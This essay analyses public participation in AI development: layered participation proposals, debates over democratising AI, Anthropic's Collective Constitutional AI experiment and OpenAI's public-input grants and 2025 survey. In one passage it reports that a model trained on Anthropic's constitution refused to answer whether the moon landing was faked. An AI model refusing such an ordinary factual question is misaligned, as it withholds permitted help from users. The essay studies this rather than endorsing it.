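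This second cause is real but doesn't apply to every decision. A legislature could decide, without knowing much about any one classroom, whether a model should be built, what data it should be trained on and whether it should be released. Suresh and colleagues list such decisions among those that participants don't get to make. The obstacle in these cases is who holds the authority, and that can change. Their survey of existing projects shows that participants have little power today, but it doesn't show that the limit is "inherent".

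### Adding layers above the model

Suresh and colleagues propose moving much of the participation closer to where people use a model. They describe three layers, using terms from carpentry. The *foundation* is the general model. The *subfloor* above it consists of shared data, tools, audits and rules for one field, such as health care or journalism. The *surface* is a particular application in a particular place.

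One of their cases is a tool that transcribes a medical appointment and writes a summary for the patient's record. The tool has to understand many accents and dialects without introducing stereotypes or medical errors, and patients need to be able to refuse it. The developer of a general model is too removed from these problems, and a single clinic, which deals with them directly, may see too few speakers of a given dialect to check the tool properly.

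The subfloor would be a group of patient organisations that pool their resources. One in a mostly Black community might collect recordings of African American Language and ask Black midwives which errors would be most dangerous in maternity care. Another might record the accents of Asian-American immigrants and flag mental health as a risk. The group would use the combined recordings to adapt a shared speech model, and keep auditing it for the dangers each community had identified. At the surface, patients and staff at one clinic would then decide whether the clinic used the tool, and could add their own tests and opt-out rules if it did.

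This is the best available answer to the cost argument, because it separates work that each place must do for itself from work that places can share. In the invented sepsis example, suppose that $80,000 of each $100,000 consultation covered questions common to all hospitals. Doing that part once and the rest at every hospital would cost $2.08 million instead of $10 million. If covering more communities made the shared part cost ten times as much, the total would rise only to $2.8 million.

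The proposal is untested. Suresh and colleagues' cases are hypothetical, though they based them on real uses of language models and talked to an expert in each field. They suggest that non-profits, local governments, advocacy organisations or unions could own the subfloor, but don't estimate what it would cost them. They also acknowledge that it could become unclear which layer is responsible for harm, that a very large subfloor could become another central power, and that people who are already overworked might have to do the work. Powerful companies could also use a subfloor for participation-washing.

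The layers can also give communities some influence over the foundation. In the journalism case, a media union could help publishers and writers negotiate together over the use of their articles as training data. An individual writer has almost no leverage over an AI company, but a large enough group might be able to demand payment or the removal of its work.

### Is participation worth what it costs?

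The dispute so far has been about how to make more participation feasible, but *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) questions whether more is desirable, and opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, Himmelreich argues that participation needs a justification because it takes money and time and can lead to worse-informed decisions. One justification would be that a system coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a scheme of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI does none of these things by itself, because a court or welfare office was already coercive before it bought any software, and the pervasive effects come from the society around the technology.

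Himmelreich and the 2020 paper agree that participation takes a lot of resources, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sloane and colleagues expect companies to cheat people out of it for that reason. Himmelreich would instead ask for less participation and put more effort into deliberation and into repairing existing democratic institutions.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it so heavily that nobody can opt out. They add that AI's effects can't be separated from society's, since developers build their values into a system when they decide, for example, what counts as fair. The coercion argument is too broad, because nobody can opt out of the electricity grid either, and few people conclude that the public should help design it. The argument about developers' values is stronger. Allegheny County had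 power over families before it had a scoring tool, but whoever chose what the tool would treat as a sign of risk influenced how officials used that power. The case for participation is therefore strongest where a system helps an institution that can already force people to do things, and much weaker for a photo app.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Maas and Moreno Inglés prefer representative groups to involving everybody in everything. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, but they note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means.

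### Regulation and ownership

Maas and Moreno Inglés's paper is most useful on a question Sloane and colleagues left out, which is how to make companies comply. They argue that participation needs "teeth" because, as long as developers choose whom to invite and which suggestions to accept, participants are like the subjects of a benevolent dictator, who may be treated well today but have no guarantee about tomorrow.

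They find few in the European Union's AI Act, whose recitals call for involving stakeholders only "when relevant" or "where appropriate". They don't think a law could list the right participants in advance, because even hospitals in the same country work differently. Instead, the law could require every design team to include an independent person or body, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to advise on whom to invite and check what the developers did with the answers. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

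A legal duty would weaken the fourth step of the cost argument, since a company loses less by paying for participation when its competitors have to pay too. But Maas and Moreno Inglés don't specify who would hear a challenge or whether that body could stop a product. If it couldn't, a developer could disclose every objection and continue with the product anyway.

They also suggest changing who owns AI. Their examples include cooperatives owned by workers or users, and James Muldoon's proposal for collective ownership at the local, regional, national or global level, with each asset managed at the smallest level possible. They admit there is no clear roadmap and note how much the industry depends on massive computing power, which makes a cooperative easier to imagine for a hospital tool than for a leading foundation model. If 100 hospitals owned the sepsis tool together, they would still pay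 for consultation at each hospital, but they could decide for themselves whether it was worth the money.

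## Do AI labs' public-input projects fit the paper's warning?

The paper's warning partly fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's public-input projects, which began after the 2022 revision and so appear in neither version. Participants gave advice but the companies made the decisions, so the projects were consultation in the paper's terms. Whether they were also participation-washing depends on how honestly the companies described the participants' limited role, and the evidence on that is mixed.

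Participants' possible influence on a chatbot depends on how its developers shape its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, an AI model does much of the comparing, using a written list of principles called a constitution. Rewriting the list can change how the chatbot behaves, so it was an obvious place for Anthropic to put the public's opinions.

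### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a small research and development lab, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write a constitution for a chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project took no money from Anthropic and kept editorial control, according to Democracy Technologies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project worked.

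A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The filter improved the answers, but it excluded people who knew little about AI and may still be affected by it.

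Participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 to start, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything off topic. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot can't do this whatever is in its constitution. A demand not to build the chatbot would have been removed for the same reason. Pandey and Saxena found a similar problem in public agencies, where the form for recording opinions had no place for a refusal.

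Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score, called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates stops a large group from outvoting a small one. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would have scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

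Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly so that the training would run smoothly. They didn't base this cut-off on any theory of how much agreement is enough. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The final public constitution had 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints beside the company's 58.

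### Why 58% was not enough

According to Democracy Technologies, 58% of participants agreed with a statement that the AI should rectify historical injustices and systemic biases, 27% disagreed, and the researchers left it out for lack of consensus. They left out a statement on prioritising the needs of marginalised communities for the same reason, with 56% for and 25% against.

Disagreement between the groups is only part of the explanation. If 58% of each group had supported the statement on injustice, its score would have been 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.34. Because one group was nearly twice the size of the other, dividing the same votes unevenly between them could have raised the score, but only to about 0.37. To pass with equal support in both groups, a statement needed about 85% in each. The rule therefore excluded many statements that most people supported, including some that didn't divide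 the groups.

Removing the statement on injustice is less damning than it looks because the researchers wrote it themselves, as one of their 21 examples, so the company wasn't refusing an idea that came from the public. The procedure also kept out a statement from the other side of American politics, that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. That statement had little support overall.

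But leaving out a contested statement isn't neutral. The resulting model had no instruction to correct for past injustice, which suited the 27% better than the 58%. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more weight in training. That would have preserved some of the disagreement that their cut-off removed.

### Did the public's principles change anything?

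Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their constitution. One used Anthropic's constitution, and the other used a constitution based on public input. The versions scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of language and mathematics. The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It matched the opinions of every US political group two or three points less closely, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version explained the evidence that it was real, while the Anthropic version refused to answer.

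So the public's list made a measurable difference. But the researchers couldn't directly test whether a model followed its principles, and participants never saw examples of how a principle might work in practice. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether participants got the chatbot they wanted.

Anthropic kept the public version as an experiment and didn't release it, but one idea did reach a product. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company added a principle to Claude's constitution about being understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and this reduced stereotype bias. However, Anthropic chose which principle to take and left most of the constitution as it was. The company reported no similar addition on impartiality, one of the biggest differences between the public's list and its own.

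In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which explains at length how Claude should behave and why, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. In the accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but doesn't mention asking the public.

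In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) complains that Anthropic's new document doesn't mention the 2023 experiment or incorporate any of its lessons. The second claim is harder to establish, because honesty was prominent on the public's list and the new document also sets high standards for it. Abiri also calls the public's list "democratically formed", but Huang and colleagues explicitly avoid presenting the views of 1,002 people as the will of the American public. Abiri argues more convincingly that publishing rules doesn't give a company the authority to make them. Abiri wants public institutions to have that authority, perhaps with citizens helping to draft the constitutions.

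### OpenAI's ten grants

OpenAI instead paid other people to design the process. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied.

The call settled much of the projects' design in advance. Moats and Ganguly, who interviewed people from half of the winning teams, point out that it required at least 500 participants per experiment and sketched an imaginary system modelled on Polis. Almost all the teams then built some variation on Polis. Moats and Ganguly trace this to shared assumptions, including that the public should discuss one general-purpose model and that the aim is to extract abstract principles everyone can accept. Ubuntu-AI was an exception. Its team worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace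 each picture back to the artists whose work it drew on, so that they could receive credit and payment. Unlike a vote on how a chatbot should behave, this gave the artists a stake in how the product earned money.

Some of the results cast doubt on one-off consultation. OpenAI reported in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) that many teams saw opinions change often, even from day to day, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information. But the team always found a small group who thought it wrong to restrict the chatbot's answers to certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting left that group with rules they strongly opposed.

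In January 2024, OpenAI promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. The study that followed in 2025 used a different method, and OpenAI named none of the ten projects in its account of it. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the grantees' participation "purely advisory". That seems fair, since OpenAI had no obligation to use what they built.

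The Collective Intelligence Project ran a separate exercise with OpenAI in June 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and ranked their concerns about AI. According to Democracy Technologies, one of the most popular statements called for sufficient regulation, and worries about too much regulation came last. This was a rare chance to see how a company responds when the public asks for outside control. OpenAI expressed support for research in line with the recommendations but didn't commit to specific steps.

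### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. The survey concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, but participants didn't read it. Each participant read 5 to 20 invented chatbot requests, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI picked requests where the best answer is a matter of opinion. Examples in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) include a question about universal basic income and a manager asking how to avoid hiring women without getting sued.

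OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure measures how closely their rankings matched the model's, not how many of them approved of the Model Spec. Four answers form six pairs. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as Hitzig and colleagues do in their later work, someone who ordered five of the six pairs as the model did would agree with it 83% of the time. Two random rankings would agree on half of the pairs on average.

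The figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. The model may have favoured answers that people like whether or not the Model Spec supports them, which would make the Spec look more popular than it is. But OpenAI deliberately chose contentious requests, and agreement on everyday ones might be higher.

Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and in a parallel test a reasoning model did the same. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It published which proposals it had and had not adopted, along with its data, so outsiders can check more of this process than of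 most consultations. It also warned that public input was less likely to change the rules at the top of its hierarchy.

The reviewers considered dangers that participants had not, such as the risk that a permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. OpenAI adds that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance on a chatbot. These are serious reasons for caution, but OpenAI had designed the survey so that people compared answers to particular requests without weighing such trade-offs. It then gave the missing trade-offs as a reason to hold back on bigger changes. With a longer process, OpenAI could have explained the dangers to participants and asked them again.

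OpenAI admits that it never checked the final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they meant. For the later study, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants, along with 297 new people, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the requests. They tested whether the criteria that people had written for a good answer could predict which answers people preferred. People preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. OpenAI could also have asked the returning participants whether its changes to the rulebook matched what they had wanted.

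The later study handled disagreement better than the 2023 vote on Polis. For each request, Hitzig and colleagues published a short list of compatible criteria, which they say often reflects the dominant views. They also published the full set, including contradictions, so anyone who thinks OpenAI sided with the wrong people can at least see who disagreed. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic context.

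### How much power did participants have?

| Question | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | OpenAI's grants (2023) | OpenAI's survey (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda? | Researchers set the task; participants could add statements | OpenAI wrote the call; ten teams designed the exercises | OpenAI chose the requests and answers |
| What did participants earn? | No figure in the paper | $100,000 for each team; no general figure for participants | No figure in OpenAI's account |
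| Did a model in use change? | Yes, by one principle in Claude 3 | OpenAI's 2024 account reports no change | OpenAI promised changes to its rulebook |
| Could participants check or refuse the result? | They could see the published data but had no final vote | Some voted on a team's policy, but not on OpenAI's use of it | They could see the published data but had no final vote |
| Did the relationship last? | The paper reports no second round | OpenAI promised more work with the teams | 685 people returned for a later study |

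Huang and colleagues give no pay figures for the people who wrote the rules, though those people may have been paid. The omission is odd because they report paying at least $15.50 an hour to the people who later compared the two models.

In 2024, before OpenAI's survey, Suresh and colleagues rated projects of this kind on a four-level scale from Delgado and colleagues. In consultation, an organiser asks people for their preferences; in inclusion, people discuss particular design choices; in collaboration, they help create the options; and in ownership, they shape the whole process. Suresh and colleagues applied the scale separately to a project's goal, participants, form of participation and stakes.

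They placed training from human ratings at the lowest level, consultation, on all four counts. The raters are usually contractors or online workers who choose between two answers by standards the developer has set. Their rating is also an example of participation as work. They placed public rulesets such as Collective Constitutional AI slightly higher, at inclusion, for their goal and choice of participants. But the stakes were low, because the effect of people's input on the model was "neither guaranteed nor transparent".

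That criticism is too harsh on one point. Huang and colleagues published the votes and showed how they merged statements, so an outsider can trace a vote as far as the written principle. It is much harder to trace how the principle affects the chatbot's behaviour. Suresh and colleagues are right that nothing was guaranteed, and no participant in any of these projects had a say in whether the company should build or release a model. Staff who want to offer more lack resources and incentives, as Groves and colleagues heard in 12 interviews for the Ada Lovelace Institute.

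### Is advice without power participation-washing?

The companies have a reasonable defence. They called these projects experiments, they published long lists of limitations, and some of the input had an effect. Divya Siddarth, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, told Democracy Technologies that the early exercises were meant to show "that it can be done". Beltoft and colleagues argued in November 2026 that non-binding input can be legitimate as long as the organiser states what role it will play. The imaginary hospital meets this condition because it told its nurses that managers would decide.

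Anthropic and its partner didn't fully meet that condition in 2023. Participants read in the instructions that the researchers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", that this chatbot would be widely used, and that by voting they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. But the researchers used the rules to train a research model that the public never got to use. They may have hoped for more when they wrote the instructions, but participants would have expected more influence than they got.

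Anthropic also oversold the project to policymakers. Its two-page memo, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), credits the method with increasing "representation, accountability, and transparency". The claim about transparency is fair, and so is the one about representation, if that means hearing from more people than just the company's staff. But the method did not make Anthropic more accountable, because participants had no way to make the company answer for ignoring them.

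OpenAI was more careful in 2025. It explained that internal reviewers made the final decisions, and it raised the concern that a heavily automated process might not be legitimate enough. Yet it also named "increasing legitimacy" as a key goal of the work. Sloane and colleagues feared that participation would bring legitimacy without giving participants power. That can happen even when a company is candid about its methods, because a headline about 1,000 people in 19 countries reaches more readers than a list of limitations.

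The charge of participation-washing is therefore strongest against the wording of the 2023 project. It is weaker against OpenAI's survey because OpenAI mostly admitted that participants had little power. Neither company has shown what it would do if the public firmly rejected something it wanted to sell.

Moats and Ganguly conclude that participation in AI shouldn't happen through AI companies alone. In September 2026 Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed an assembly independent of both the labs and governments. Both had been close to the earlier projects. OpenAI thanked Landemore in its report on the grants, and Huang and colleagues thanked Tang for support and guidance. An independent assembly could set its own agenda and ask whether a company should build a model at all, but independence alone wouldn't oblige the company to accept the answer.
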